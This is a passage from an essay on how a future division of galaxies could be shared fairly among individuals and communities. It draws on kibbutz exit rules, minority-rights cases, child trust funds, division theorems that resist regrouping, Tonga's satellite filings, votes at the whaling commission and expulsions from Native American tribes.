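This is discouraging for anyone who expects shared values alone to hold a community together. But the data don't isolate the effect of forfeiture, because no kibbutz in them let members take their share when they left. A rich kibbutz has better houses and a better dining hall, and people might have stayed for those even if they could have taken their share. The census sample also doesn't identify which kibbutz a person lived in, so Abramitzky couldn't check whether wealth kept the most skilled members in particular from leaving. *Review of: The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, a Bank of Israel review of his later book, adds that results for 1983 to 1995 may not hold for other periods.

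A community that owns galaxies also differs from a kibbutz in what leavers could earn. People who left a kibbutz had skills and could find jobs. If human work loses most of its value, as Peterson and colleagues expect, both incomes in the model fall towards zero. A leaver would then have nothing to live on, and the community could keep everyone in with very little wealth. But there would be no difference in earnings left to insure, so the reason for forfeiture would be gone. The kibbutz example therefore supports forfeiting galaxies less than it first seems to. A community would have to defend forfeiture by pointing to projects that need many galaxies, and for those a half share might be enough.

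### Leaving a galaxy

While everybody still lives near Earth, leaving a community mostly means changing an entry in a register. Leaving becomes much harder once people live in the galaxies they own. If the 17.5 billion galaxies that Ord counts were evenly spaced, neighbours would be about 10 million light years apart. Moving to the next galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light would take 100 million years and require a ship that could last that long. If someone asked a court in that galaxy to order her release, she would wait at least 20 million years for an answer. Any protection for people who want to leave would therefore have to be in place locally from the start, perhaps enforced by the nightwatchmen that Forethought describes.

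The expansion of space also limits where she can go. A ship leaving Earth today could cover 16.5 billion light years. A settler who has used up 12 billion of those at close to the speed of light has only 4.5 billion left. She can reach about 2 per cent of the volume that was open to her when she set out, and she can no longer return to Earth. If the galaxies in her name lie on the other side of the sky, she may be legally able to keep them when she leaves the group, but she can never live in them. Settlers who want a usable right of exit should therefore hold some of their share near their destination.

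Unlike the settler, her children didn't choose to go. A community's headcount share doesn't include anyone born after the cut-off date, so a rule that returns 10 galaxies to each founder gives those children none. The community could instead divide its holding equally among all living members whenever somebody leaves. But if one couple among the 25 conservers had eight children, each of the 33 members would have about 7.6 galaxies, and that family of ten could leave with about 76, having brought 20. If the children could claim only from what their parents brought, each of the ten would have 2.

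Children would also need to know that there is somewhere else to live. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, but even those children lived near people who were not Amish. Most young people from kibbutzim met outsiders during military service, if not before. A child in a galaxy owned by one community might never meet anybody who lives differently, and her teachers could easily leave such people out of history lessons.

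Someone who leaves could start a new life with a single star rather than a galaxy. The conservers, or any other community, could be required to keep 1 per cent of the stars in every galaxy open to people who leave, and to provide a ship to anyone who asked. Across 250 galaxies, the open stars would add up to 2.5 galaxies' worth, a quarter of one founder's share. If they were scattered at random in a region as crowded as the Sun's, the nearest would usually be about 20 or 30 light years away. At a tenth of the speed of light, the trip would take two or three centuries, so people with today's lifespans would die on the way unless they could sleep through it. Conservers who want every star left alone would object to even this much settlement.

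## What happens to minorities inside a group?

Most people who lose a vote stay where they are, and the winners may use the losers' part of the galaxies for something they oppose. When the majority in each state controls the whole share, 31 of the 100 people in the example are in this position:

| Aim | People | Outvoted at home | Proportion outvoted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Builders | 50 | 8 | 16% |
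| Conservers | 25 | 18 | 72% |
| Devout | 25 | 5 | 20% |

Conservers do worst because they are spread across all three states. If states receive shares by population, conservers control 100 galaxies, compared with 250 if each person holds a share.

In ordinary politics, people who lose a vote on taxes may win the next one on schools. But each person in the example has one fixed aim, so the large state's 42 builders could win every vote even if the state voted separately on each of its 600 galaxies. The state could instead divide its galaxies in proportion to its citizens' aims, giving 420 to builders, 130 to conservers and 50 to the devout. If all three states did this, each aim would get as much as it does with equal personal shares. But a majority that already controls all of its state's galaxies has little reason to adopt this rule, so the treaty that sets the shares would have to require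 it.

### How disagreement returns

Value communities begin with nobody outvoted, since people join others who want the same thing. Their children may not. Suppose that in each generation one person in ten grows up preferring one of the other two aims, with both equally likely, and that everyone stays in the community of her birth. After *n* generations, the fraction of people who disagree with their community's original aim is

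*dₙ = ⅔(1 − 0.85ⁿ)*

This gives 10 people in 100 after one generation and about 32 after four, one more than the states began with. In the long run the figure approaches two-thirds, and at that level someone's community is no help in predicting what she wants.

The rate of one in ten is invented, but it isn't extreme. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 28 per cent of American adults had left the religion of their childhood, while in India and Nigeria hardly anyone had. If people could take their shares with them when they left a group, fewer dissenters would remain in it.

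### Dissenters, and women

Green (1994), in *Internal Minorities and their Rights*, argues that the reasons for protecting a minority from the majority also apply within the minority. If conservers can ask for protection from the builders who outnumber them, a few dissenting conservers can ask for protection from the rest. The dissenters may need it more, because they are outnumbered both inside their group and outside it. Green doesn't think the freedom to leave is enough, since people seldom choose the culture they grow up in and often find it wrenching to give up.

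A small group could answer that it can't meet the same obligations as a state. A language with 300 speakers might die out if a dozen families stopped teaching it to their children, while the same loss would hardly affect a country of 60 million. This is a serious reason to treat endangered cultures gently, but a much weaker reason to do the same for a community that owns millions of galaxies.

People can also lack power inside a group without being few. Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, argues that special rights for groups often strengthen men's control over women, because many groups care most about governing marriage, divorce and the family. (She later regretted the title, according to *Multiculturalism without Culture*.)

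One of Okin's examples is the Indian case of Shah Bano, whose husband divorced her after some 40 years of marriage. In 1985 India's Supreme Court ordered him to support her under a general law against leaving dependants destitute. Many Muslims objected to a court in a mostly Hindu country interpreting their religious law, and in 1986 the government passed a law meant to reverse the ruling. In 2001 the Supreme Court interpreted the new law as still requiring husbands to provide fairly for their divorced wives' future.

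Defenders of group rights say that control over family law helps a religion survive, and that women benefit from its survival too. Okin replies that men rarely have to give up equal treatment to keep their religion. Another objection is that outsiders misread a group's practices. The political theorist Bonnie Honig, a respondent in the book reviewed in the Washington Examiner's *Feminism VS. Multiculturalism?*, argued that veiling can serve women's own interests, for instance by making it easier to work among men. Okin partly meets this objection by demanding that any group claiming rights consult its women, not just its elders.

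In *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin objects to special rights that keep a culture going, but denies that she wants to extinguish cultures. She thinks a culture's members should decide its future by using their individual rights. A community's title to galaxies would be a very large special right of this kind. Okin suggests that groups seeking official recognition should first make men and women equal in marriage and divorce. Whoever hands out galaxies could set the same condition, although a community might drop its reforms once it had them.

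### Protection from outsiders, restriction of members

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher, defends some group rights by distinguishing two kinds of claim. A group may seek external protections, which limit what outsiders can do to it, or internal restrictions, which limit what its own members can do. He thinks liberals should often accept external protections but generally reject restrictions on members' basic freedoms.

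Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, explains why minorities can still need external protections when individual rights are respected. One of his concerns is that a majority can move into a minority's homeland within the same country and outvote it there. In the example, the small state has seven conservers and three builders. If five builders move in from the large state, builders win control by eight votes to seven, and the conservers lose all 100 of the state's galaxies even though nobody has lost the right to speak, worship or vote. The small state could protect itself by making newcomers wait 20 years before they vote on galaxies.

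Many rules, however, both protect and restrict. A ban on selling communal land keeps out rich buyers, but it also prevents members from borrowing against their plots. Kymlicka accepts this as a by-product of protecting the land. A community that forbids members to take galaxies with them when they leave could defend its rule the same way, perhaps sincerely. One test is whether a milder rule would protect the group equally well. If a reserve needs 200 galaxies and the conservers have 250, they can't justify keeping all 250.

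Whether a rule is unjust and who may overturn it are separate questions. Kymlicka is reluctant to let a state impose liberal rules on a self-governing people, and would allow outside force only against gross abuses such as slavery and mass torture.

### Who may overrule a membership rule?

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978) concerned a membership rule that the Pueblo, a tribe in New Mexico, had adopted in 1939. The rule admitted the children of men who married outside the tribe but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, a member, married a Navajo man in 1941. Their children grew up on the reservation and stayed there as adults, yet they couldn't vote in tribal elections. If their mother died, they would have no right to remain, to inherit her home or to take over her interest in the communal land.

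The Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968 forbids tribes to deny people the equal protection of their laws. Martinez tried to persuade the tribe to change the rule, then sued. The trial judge upheld the rule, saying that courts which overturn such decisions "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". An appeals court disagreed, partly because the rule was fairly new and poorly identified who was culturally Santa Claran.

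The U.S. Supreme Court then ruled, by seven votes to one, that federal courts couldn't hear the case. Congress had let those courts review a tribe's detention of a person, but had left other complaints under the Act to the tribes' own institutions. The justices didn't decide whether the rule was fair, and noted that Congress could give the courts more power. Justice White dissented because people would have to seek a remedy from the authorities they were complaining about. In 2012, 34 years after the ruling, the Pueblo's members voted to admit the children of women who marry out.

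Sandra Lovelace got a different answer from the UN Human Rights Committee. She was a Maliseet woman from the Tobique reserve in New Brunswick who lost her legal status as an Indian under Canada's Indian Act when she married a man without that status in 1970. An Indian man who married a woman without status kept his. After her marriage broke down, Lovelace wanted to live on the reserve again, and she complained to the Committee.

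Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right of members of minorities to enjoy their culture with others in their group. In *Lovelace v. Canada* (1981), the UN Human Rights Committee found that Canada had violated this right. The Tobique reserve was the only place where Lovelace could live in her community, and the Committee concluded that keeping her out was neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve the tribe's identity. It accepted that some limits on who may live on a reserve could be justified.

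The American court let the Pueblo decide on a rule it had made itself, whereas the Committee was correcting a state, because Canada's Parliament had written the Indian Act. The Committee therefore never had to decide whether outsiders may override a people that governs itself. It also had no power to enforce its decision. Canada amended the Act in 1985, and more than 100,000 people gained or regained status in the years that followed.

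The 1985 amendments also let bands, the local First Nations governments, take control of their own membership. Sawridge, a small band in Alberta with oil wealth, resisted admitting women whom the amendments had reinstated, until a federal court ordered it in 2003 to admit a group of them. Each new member of a wealthy band leaves less for the others. The conservers would also be tempted to keep people out, since admitting five more people to a community of 25 with 250 galaxies would cut each member's share from 10 galaxies to 8.3.

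Ayelet Shachar's *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001) proposes dividing authority between the group and the state. In family law, for example, a religious body could decide who is married and who belongs, while the state decides who gets the house and who pays support. If one authority failed its members, they could turn to the other at agreed points, which would give leaders a reason to treat them better. Under this arrangement, the Pueblo might have refused to count the Martinez children as members while another court let them inherit the home.

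Questions of property and membership can be hard to separate. The Martinez home stood on communal land, so a court that awarded it to the children would also have been deciding who could live among the tribe. Women who go to an outside court may win the property but lose their families' goodwill, and leaders who feel threatened may make their rules stricter. Ownership of distant galaxies is easier to separate from membership than ownership of a house in a village. The conservers could deny someone a vote without taking her 10 galaxies, as long as an outside court protected her title.

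### Universal floors

In *AI 2040*, the bans on slavery and torture apply everywhere as a minimum, so they would protect people whatever their group decides. But according to the scenario's supplement on space, superintelligent systems might have to think hard about exactly what the bans cover, including which experiences count as bad for the one who has them.

A community could obey both bans and still keep its children from ever hearing a doubt about its beliefs. Parents might ask an AI system to keep the family faithful forever, and others might copy them to show that they were equally devout. History gives only limited support to some people's expectation that dogmatic settlers would change anyway. Few creeds have stayed the same for even a thousand years, but nobody could monitor every lesson and conversation during that time.

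Indoctrination is hard to ban because all parents influence what their children believe, and nearly every family would break a rule against children agreeing with their parents. It would be more practical to ban particular methods, such as lying to children about whether other societies exist or altering their brains so that they can't change their minds. In the discussion under *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, its author suggests that forcibly aligning one's children with oneself could count as violating universal rights.

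Holders might also accept a floor but exempt themselves from the parts that matter most. Okin points out that states attached more reservations to the UN convention on discrimination against women than to any other human rights treaty, mostly for cultural or religious reasons. Many objected to Article 16, which gives men and women equal rights in marriage and divorce. States made no such cultural exceptions to the 1965 convention on racial discrimination.

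Enforcement would be harder in space than on Earth. Parrack, in an online discussion of space governance, imagines people launching ships to stop a distant society from torturing its inhabitants. If defending a star system is much easier than attacking one, the rescuers could do nothing when they arrived. This is one reason Forethought wants to send a nightwatchman with every probe.

Forethought thinks that with enough settlements, some are bound to go badly wrong. If one galaxy in a million did, that would be 20,000 of the 20 billion galaxies. The nightwatchman it proposes would therefore stay more powerful than anyone in the settlement, monitor large industrial projects, and check how people use their computing power. Every probe leaving for another star would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman.

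The proposal lists several of its own drawbacks. If the code covers too much and is hard to change, it could stop moral progress, and if it covers too little, people will find ways around it. A bug shared by identical nightwatchmen would endanger every settlement at once, but using many different designs makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. Extensive surveillance also conflicts with some people's ideas of privacy and freedom. Forethought suggests that nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, although this would not prevent suffering inside a galaxy.

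A more basic limitation for internal minorities is that the code forbids only seizing other people's property, destroying the universe and creating suffering on an astronomical scale. A settlement that tortured a single dissenter might break none of these rules, so the nightwatchman would need more rules than Forethought's code contains even to uphold the bans in *AI 2040*. The code otherwise leaves settlements to govern themselves, so it wouldn't help the conservers in the large state either.

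A longer code would need a way to change, and Forethought suggests that everyone could vote on new prohibitions. But settlers in most of the reachable volume could never send a vote back to Earth, although they could still receive changes that voters on Earth made soon after the settlers left. A voting system based on Earth would therefore bind most settlements to changes they could not vote on.

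### Children and others who can't manage property

Personal shares protect conservers from a builder majority, but not a child from her parents. About 2.4 billion people are under 18, so an equal division today would put roughly 6 billion galaxies in children's names, and somebody else would decide how to use those galaxies. In the example, a couple with six children would control 80 galaxies and a couple without children 20, even though every person had the same share. The parents could fill the children's 60 galaxies with temples before any of the children were old enough to object.

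Husbands could have similar power over their wives' shares. Okin observes that human rights documents mostly protect people against states, while women are often harmed by men they live with. Under the common law, an English husband took control of most of his wife's property, and Parliament did not fully reverse this until 1882. A personal share would need legal protection from this kind of control wherever its owner might live.

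A 1906 law gave each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll of the Osage Nation in Oklahoma a headright, an equal personal share of the income from the tribe's minerals. Oil made the headrights extremely valuable. Local courts appointed guardians, many of them white businessmen and lawyers, for children and for adults whom officials considered incompetent. Many guardians stole from their wards. In the early 1920s dozens of Osage died violently or in suspicious circumstances, and some of the killers wanted headrights that they or their relatives could inherit. In 1925 Congress barred most outsiders from inheriting headrights from people with at least half Osage ancestry.

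A safer rule for children would freeze their shares until they grow up. Britain did this with its Child Trust Funds, accounts for children born between September 2002 and the start of 2011. The government typically paid in £250, with more for poorer families. Parents could choose the investments, but normally nobody could withdraw the money until the child turned 18. This protected the money from parents, but by 2024 around 670,000 young adults had still not claimed theirs.

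Freezing children's galaxies for 18 years would lose only about 54 of the 20 billion, even if the wait applied to everyone. It is harder to decide when a child is ready to choose. If parents controlled everything she learned, she might come of age and immediately sign her galaxies over to their community. The rules could at least require her to spend some time among people who live differently before making a permanent choice.

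Some people will never be able to manage a share, such as those with severe intellectual disabilities or advanced dementia. When a young person with one of the British accounts lacked the mental capacity to handle money, parents usually had to apply to a court for access, and many found the process too burdensome. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) favours helping people make their own decisions over having someone else decide for them. That works for many people, but not for someone who can't express any preference.

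A trustee could hold such a person's galaxies under terms that forbid selling or pledging them, much as a spendthrift trust protects an inheritance from creditors. If she once had clear wishes, the trustee could follow them. Otherwise the trustee has to choose a use, and even leaving the galaxies alone favours some people over others. If five of the 100 people could never decide, leaving their 50 galaxies untouched would give the conservers what they want, while settling them would favour the builders. The trustee could divide the 50 in proportion to everyone else's aims, or lease them out temporarily to pay for the five people's care.

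## Can people gain by splitting, merging or enlarging groups?

So far the builders, the conservers and the devout have each formed a single group. Whether they would stay that way depends on the rule for dividing the galaxies. If every community gets an equal share, each of the three receives 333 galaxies. But the builders could register as two communities of 25, even if they agree about everything. Each of the four communities would then receive 250 galaxies, and the builders would control 500.

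The others can copy them. If the conservers also split in two, five communities get 200 galaxies each, so the builders and the conservers have 400 apiece and the devout have 200. The devout then have a reason to split too. The process stops only when each of the 100 people is a separate community with 10 galaxies, which is the same as equal personal shares.

Officials could refuse to register sham splits, but they would have trouble recognising them. If the devout belong to two rival faiths, they have a genuine reason to register twice, and doing so would raise their total from 333 to 500. Builders could invent a doctrinal dispute shortly before registration closed to get a larger share too.

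Governments have tried this too. In 1944 the Soviet Union asked for a seat in the planned United Nations for each of its 16 republics. Soviet leaders expected to be outvoted, and they could point out that Britain's dominions, such as Canada and Australia, would have their own seats. The Soviet Union got three seats, one for the whole union and one each for Ukraine and Byelorussia.

### Weights that depend on size

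An equal share for every community is one member of a larger family of rules. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derive bargaining solutions in which the power of a group with *c* members is proportional to *c^α*, where α is a constant of zero or more. A treaty could use the same weights to divide galaxies. At α = 0 every group counts equally, at α = ½ its weight is the square root of its membership, and α = 1 gives the headcount rule. If a group splits into two halves, their combined weight is

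*2(c/2)^α = 2^(1−α) c^α*

Splitting therefore doubles a group's weight at α = 0, raises it by 41 per cent at ½, leaves it unchanged at 1 and halves it at 2. In the example, the galaxies go as follows:

| Weight of a group | Builders as one group | Builders as two groups | Conservers and devout apart | Conservers and devout merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 333 | 500 | 667 | 500 |
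| Square root of members | 414 | 500 | 586 | 500 |
| Members | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Members squared | 667 | 500 | 333 | 500 |

The number 500 recurs because both moves happen to leave groups of equal size. With square-root weights, the builders could get much more by splitting further while the others stayed together. As 50 one-person communities, they would have a combined weight of 50, against 5 each for the conservers and the devout, and would receive 833 galaxies.

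Groups gain by merging when weights are squared. If the conservers and the devout register together, they get 500 galaxies, 167 more than they would separately, although they want different things and still have to divide the galaxies between them. The builders could prevent this by merging with the conservers first. That group of 75 would get 900 galaxies, up from 833 for its two parts, and leave the devout with 100. As α rises, the largest group's share grows until it gets everything, as the majority already does in a state where it controls the whole share.

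### Why only proportional division resists both

The headcount rule is the only row of the table in which regrouping changes nothing, and this is no accident of the numbers. In 1982 the game theorist Barry O'Neill studied bankruptcies in which creditors might combine their claims, or one creditor might divide a claim among dummies. He asked which rules make both moves pointless. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, prove a more general version of his answer. If claimant *i* has a claim *cᵢ* and there is an amount *E* to divide, the rule has to be

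*xᵢ = (cᵢ / Σⱼ cⱼ) × E*

The proof assumes that the rule hands out everything, gives nobody a negative amount, and works however people distribute the same total of claims among themselves. It also requires at least three possible claimants. With only two, any merger leaves one party holding everything, so every rule passes.

The reasoning is fairly simple for a headcount. If regrouping never matters, what a set of people receives can depend only on how many of them there are. Call that amount *w(n)* for *n* people. When a community of *m + n* people splits, the parts must get as much as the whole did, so

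*w(m + n) = w(m) + w(n)*

Each extra person therefore adds the same amount, and since all 100 people get 1,000 galaxies, that amount is 10. O'Neill also assumed that the rule ignores claimants' names and responds smoothly to changes in their claims, but later economists showed that he didn't need either assumption. Ju and colleagues add that it is enough to rule out gains from mergers and splits involving two claimants, which are also the easiest to arrange.

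People can also move between communities that already exist. Hervé Moulin's *Equal or proportional division of a surplus, and other methods* (1987) uses a condition called No Advantageous Reallocation, under which no set of claimants can raise its total by shifting claims among its members. Proportional shares meet this condition, and so do equal shares, since both communities still get 333 galaxies if ten people move from the conservers to the devout. Mixtures of the two also meet it. For example, a treaty could divide half the galaxies equally among the communities and half by headcount, giving the builders 417 and the other two 292 each. But the condition only rules out gains from moving claims among a fixed list of communities. If the builders can register a second community under this treaty, their total rises from 417 to 500.

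The theorem does not specify what to count. Ju and colleagues allow several kinds of claim, each with its own weight. The Māori formula for deepwater quota, which combines population and coastline, has this form, so two iwi that merged would get the same total as they did separately. Groups would also gain nothing by splitting or merging if galaxies were divided in proportion to wealth, so a rule can meet this condition and still be very unfair.

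Small departures from proportionality bring back the incentives to split or merge. If every community were guaranteed at least 50 galaxies, a single builder could register alone and get 50, instead of adding 10 to her group's share. A maximum of 400 galaxies per community would make the builders split. A minimum of 30 members would make the conservers and the devout merge, since each group would get nothing by itself. The seabed study's formula with a minimum and a maximum share has the first two problems, although a state can't split as easily as a club can.

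Awarding only whole galaxies can also let people gain by merging. Ju and colleagues note that no rule meets all their conditions if every award has to be a whole number. By Ord's unrounded count, each of 8 billion people is due 2.1875 galaxies. If the organisers rounded each award down, 16 people would get 32 galaxies in total by registering separately, but 35 by registering as one community. Letting people own parts of a galaxy would solve this.

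Differences between galaxies are harder to deal with, because the theorem assumes a uniform good such as money. The organisers could divide bidding budgets in proportion to membership and then hold an auction like Dworkin's. Groups would not increase their combined budget by splitting or merging, but members of a large bloc could still keep prices down by agreeing not to bid against each other.

### Bargaining without a formula

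If no treaty fixes the weights, groups have to negotiate, and people can then lose by merging. Suppose three people must all agree on how to divide 1,000 galaxies, and nobody gets any if they fail. As equal bargainers, they get about 333 each. If two of them merge and send one negotiator, each side gets 500, which leaves each member of the pair with 250. The economist John Harsanyi described this effect, now known as the joint-bargaining paradox, in 1977.

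Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, give a formula for such cases. If there are *p* parties and a person's own party has *c* members, she gets

*1 / (p × c)*

of the total. This is 1/3 before the merger and 1/4 after it. They also show that five other well-known ways of predicting how groups share a gain agree with this solution when nothing happens unless everyone consents, so the paradox doesn't depend on an unusual theory. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, in *Bargaining and membership*, repeat an explanation by the economists Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues, which is that a merger turns several "rights to talk" into one and so helps the outsiders.

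The formula gives strange results for the 100 people. If the builders, the conservers and the devout negotiate as three parties, each of the 25 conservers gets 13.3 galaxies. If one conserver leaves and the others accept her as a fourth party, she gets 250. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga study a model in which the members of one group each choose whether to stay in it or bargain alone. They prove that members who change their minds one at a time always reach a stable arrangement. Here, the stable arrangement is 25 conservers bargaining separately against two blocs, which makes 27 parties and gives the conservers 926 galaxies between them.

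In practice, nobody would give a person 250 galaxies for leaving her group. The calculation assumes that every party can block the whole deal and that the others must recognise anyone who leaves her group as a new party. A conference that decides whom to admit can refuse to recognise her, as many countries at a peace conference would refuse to recognise a breakaway province, but its power to refuse then matters more than any argument about the shares.

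Chae and Heidhues show in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* that negotiators can gain by merging when talks are not all-or-nothing. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, gives an example from earlier work in which two partners negotiate with an outsider. If the partners could produce 2.5 units on their own, merging raises the amount each expects to get from 1.22 to 1.25. If poor information means they could produce only 2, merging lowers that amount from 1.135 to 1.125.

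Vidal-Puga then changes the procedure so that a group's chance of having its proposal put to the others is proportional to its size, which means members keep their rights to talk when they merge. In the case with poor information, each partner now expects 1.167 and so gains from the merger. When three people divide 1,000 galaxies under this procedure, the merged pair gets 667. The journal version of the paper, Vidal-Puga (2012), finds that merging never hurts in convex games, where a newcomer adds at least as much to a large group as to a small one. Weighting groups by size therefore helps in negotiations for much the same reason that it helps in a formula.

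Groups that can't change their size may still change how they make decisions. In *Group bargaining*, Sethi and Yoo model two groups that must each ratify a deal by some majority of their members. The total a group receives doesn't depend on its size, but it rises with the majority the group requires. If the builders needed 90 per cent of their members to approve a treaty and the conservers needed 51 per cent, the conservers would have to offer the builders more. Leaders could adopt such a rule shortly before talks began and say, perhaps truthfully, that it protected their minorities.

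### Changing the number of people

When shares are set by headcount, people in a fixed population can't gain by regrouping, but a group can still gain by growing. Suppose officials recount every generation, children keep their parents' aims, and builders have four children per couple while everyone else has two. After one generation, there are 100 builders among 150 people, and they hold 667 of the 1,000 galaxies. After five generations, they are 1,600 of 1,650 people and hold 970 galaxies. A community whose faith encourages large families would gain in this way even if its members didn't intend to.

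Minds that run as software could multiply much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that such minds could copy themselves as quickly as somebody could supply the hardware, so population changes that take humans centuries might take a small part of one lifetime. If one of the 100 people were a digital mind and her numbers doubled every day, there would be 1,024 of her after ten days. A headcount that included them all would give them 912 galaxies. Refusing to count digital minds would prevent this, but Shulman and Bostrom think that some of them could have interests as strong as ours, or stronger, in which case the refusal would wrong a great many of them.

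Signing people up takes fewer resources than having children or making copies. A community that receives 10 galaxies per member could pay an indifferent person the value of one galaxy to enrol and keep the other nine. If several communities competed for him, their offers would rise towards the value of all 10, and he would in effect be selling his share. He would get less if the communities agreed not to compete, or if he didn't realise that leaving meant losing his galaxies.

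A rule against paying people to join a community would be hard to write, because communities also gain members through legitimate persuasion. A register can't show which members were persuaded and which were paid. Registrars can at least check that each member exists and has signed up only once. The rest of the problem shrinks if members keep control of their shares, because a community then gains little from people who don't care about its cause.

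A community gains by growing if officials keep recounting its members and adjusting its share. If its share is fixed permanently, the remaining members gain whenever someone leaves, unless leavers take their shares with them.

### Cut-off dates, and copies counted as one

Counting individuals only once, as on Drexler's Inheritance Day, is the best protection against people having children or making copies to gain shares, but its success depends on how much warning they get. If a treaty announced the count ten years ahead, people could have more children to enlarge their family's share, and digital minds could make billions of copies. Setting the date in the past would leave no time to respond, but it would exclude everyone born since. At today's birth rate, a date two years back would exclude about 260 million children. The treaty could include children conceived before anyone had proposed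 the count, though a leak from the negotiations might be enough to start people adding children and copies.

A reserve for later generations brings back a weaker incentive to enlarge a group. Suppose the 100 people set aside 200 galaxies for newcomers, and the builders have 100 children while the other two groups have 50 between them. The builders' children get 133 of the 200 galaxies. They would have received 100 if the builders had had two children per couple, so the larger families gain 33 galaxies, compared with 167 under a full recount. That incentive may be worth accepting to give later generations something.

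Another suggestion is to count a person and all her copies as one claimant. This works well at first, when the copies have almost everything in common. After fifty years apart, one might be a builder and another devout, but they would still have to share a single vote or set of galaxies. An official could recognise a copy as a separate person once it had changed enough, but then people would make copies and send them away to change so that they could claim extra shares.

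The rule also fails to cover minds that aren't copies. Someone who wanted more supporters could create minds that had none of her memories but were certain to share her aims. They would be more like children than duplicates, and any similarity test that covered them would also cover some ordinary families.

It would be easier to trace where a mind came from than to decide whether two minds are the same person. Whoever creates a mind, by copying, programming or giving birth, would have to provide for it from her own share, so officials would need to know who made it. But the burden would fall on the new minds, who never agreed to it. If a person with 10 galaxies made 1,023 copies of herself and divided everything equally, each of the 1,024 minds would have about a hundredth of a galaxy. That is still hundreds of millions of stars, but another thousandfold round or two of copying would leave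 each mind very little. A society that counts people only once therefore also needs to decide how much a maker must provide for each mind she creates.

### Tonga's orbital filings

A satellite in geostationary orbit stays above one point on the equator. Satellites that use the same frequencies must be spaced apart, and a spacing of two degrees leaves room for 180. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates these positions, has mostly let states claim them first come, first served. Between 1988 and 1990 Tonga, a Pacific kingdom with about 95,000 people and no satellites, filed for 16 positions. Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation that then handled much of the world's satellite traffic, accused it of speculating. Tonga gave up ten and kept six.

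Tonga's commercial motive is well documented. A company called Tongasat, in which the king's daughter held a large stake, managed the positions and offered to rent them to foreign operators for around $2 million a year each. Tonga may have filed for 16 because it expected to have to give some up, but that is only an inference. Its defenders could argue that rich states had already taken many of the best positions for free, and that a poor country had as much right to earn money from the orbit.

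A member of any size could make as many claims as it liked, so Tonga didn't need to split itself or recruit anyone. It had asked for one position for every 6,000 Tongans. At that rate, India would have been entitled to more than 140,000 positions.

In 1997 the Union's members began to require evidence that a planned satellite was real, such as the name of its manufacturer. This made empty claims harder to keep, but it also favoured countries that could afford satellites. A similar test for galaxies would require claimants to show that they had ships, which would give those with ships most of the advantage they would have under first come, first served.

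### Votes on whaling

Any state can join the International Whaling Commission, even one without a coast, and every member has one vote. A proposed moratorium on commercial whaling failed in 1972, when 14 states voted on it. In 1982, 37 states took part, and it passed by 25 votes to 7 with five abstentions. It needed three-quarters of the votes cast for or against, so it would have failed if two of the 25 had voted against it.

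Many of the newcomers opposed whaling, and press reports later claimed that campaigners had helped some small states to join and pay their fees. From the 1990s a number of Caribbean, Pacific and African states joined and voted with Japan, which wanted whaling to resume and was giving many of them aid. In 2006 Japan's side won a vote, 33 to 32, on a non-binding declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary.

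There is some direct evidence that Japan used aid to win support. In 2001 Masayuki Komatsu, a senior official in its fisheries agency, told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that Japan had no military power to rely on and so used diplomacy and development aid. A year earlier Atherton Martin, a minister in Dominica, had resigned over his government's vote against a whale sanctuary. He blamed the vote on Japanese pressure. Japan's government denied buying votes.

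It is harder to show that aid changed any particular vote. Japan also gives aid to many countries that have nothing to do with whaling, and some island governments have their own reasons to resist limits on what people may catch. Likewise, a state that accepted campaigners' help with its fees in the early 1980s may have opposed whaling anyway.

Recruitment achieved less than its organisers might have hoped because lifting the whaling moratorium requires three-quarters of the votes. Against 32 opponents, Japan's side would have needed 96 votes, more than the Commission's entire membership. In 2011 the members agreed that governments must pay their fees by bank transfer from an official account, which makes it harder for anyone else to pay for them. Japan left the Commission in 2019. If states held equal shares of the galaxies and anyone could found a new state, recruiters would have much more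 to offer than fisheries aid, and they wouldn't need a supermajority.

### Expulsions from Native American tribes

Native American tribes decide who belongs to them, and federal courts have rarely interfered since the *Santa Clara Pueblo* ruling. A 1988 law lets tribes distribute some of their casino profits to members, and many tribes pay every adult the same amount. If a tribe with a fixed sum to distribute expels a quarter of its members, each remaining member's payment rises by a third.

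In 2004 the Redding Rancheria, a tribe in northern California, expelled 76 of its roughly 295 members, all from one family. The dispute was about whether their ancestor was the daughter of an original member. The family produced DNA evidence that she was, but lost anyway. If the tribe kept paying out the same total, the other 219 members would each have received 35 per cent more.

The Pechanga Band in southern California expelled more than 200 adults in two rounds, in 2004 and 2006, when members were reportedly receiving well over $100,000 a year each. An anthropologist the tribe had hired concluded that the second group's ancestor did belong to the tribe.

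The tribes' officials say they were correcting their rolls, and old rolls do contain mistakes. The people they expelled say the reasons were money and control of tribal elections. The payments show who gained but not why people voted as they did, and neither tribe has said money was the reason. Large payments can't be the whole explanation, because leaders of the Nooksack Tribe in Washington State set out to remove 306 of about 2,000 members although the tribe paid its members little or nothing from its casinos. Many tribes that do make large payments have never expelled members on this scale, and in 2013 the Federated Indians of Graton Rancheria, who own a large casino near San Francisco, changed their constitution to protect members from expulsion.

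A community that holds galaxies could remove the financial motive for expelling members by letting anyone it expels take a full share. But if people who resigned got only half a share, some might misbehave to get expelled, so the two amounts shouldn't differ much.

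## Can persons own shares that groups use?

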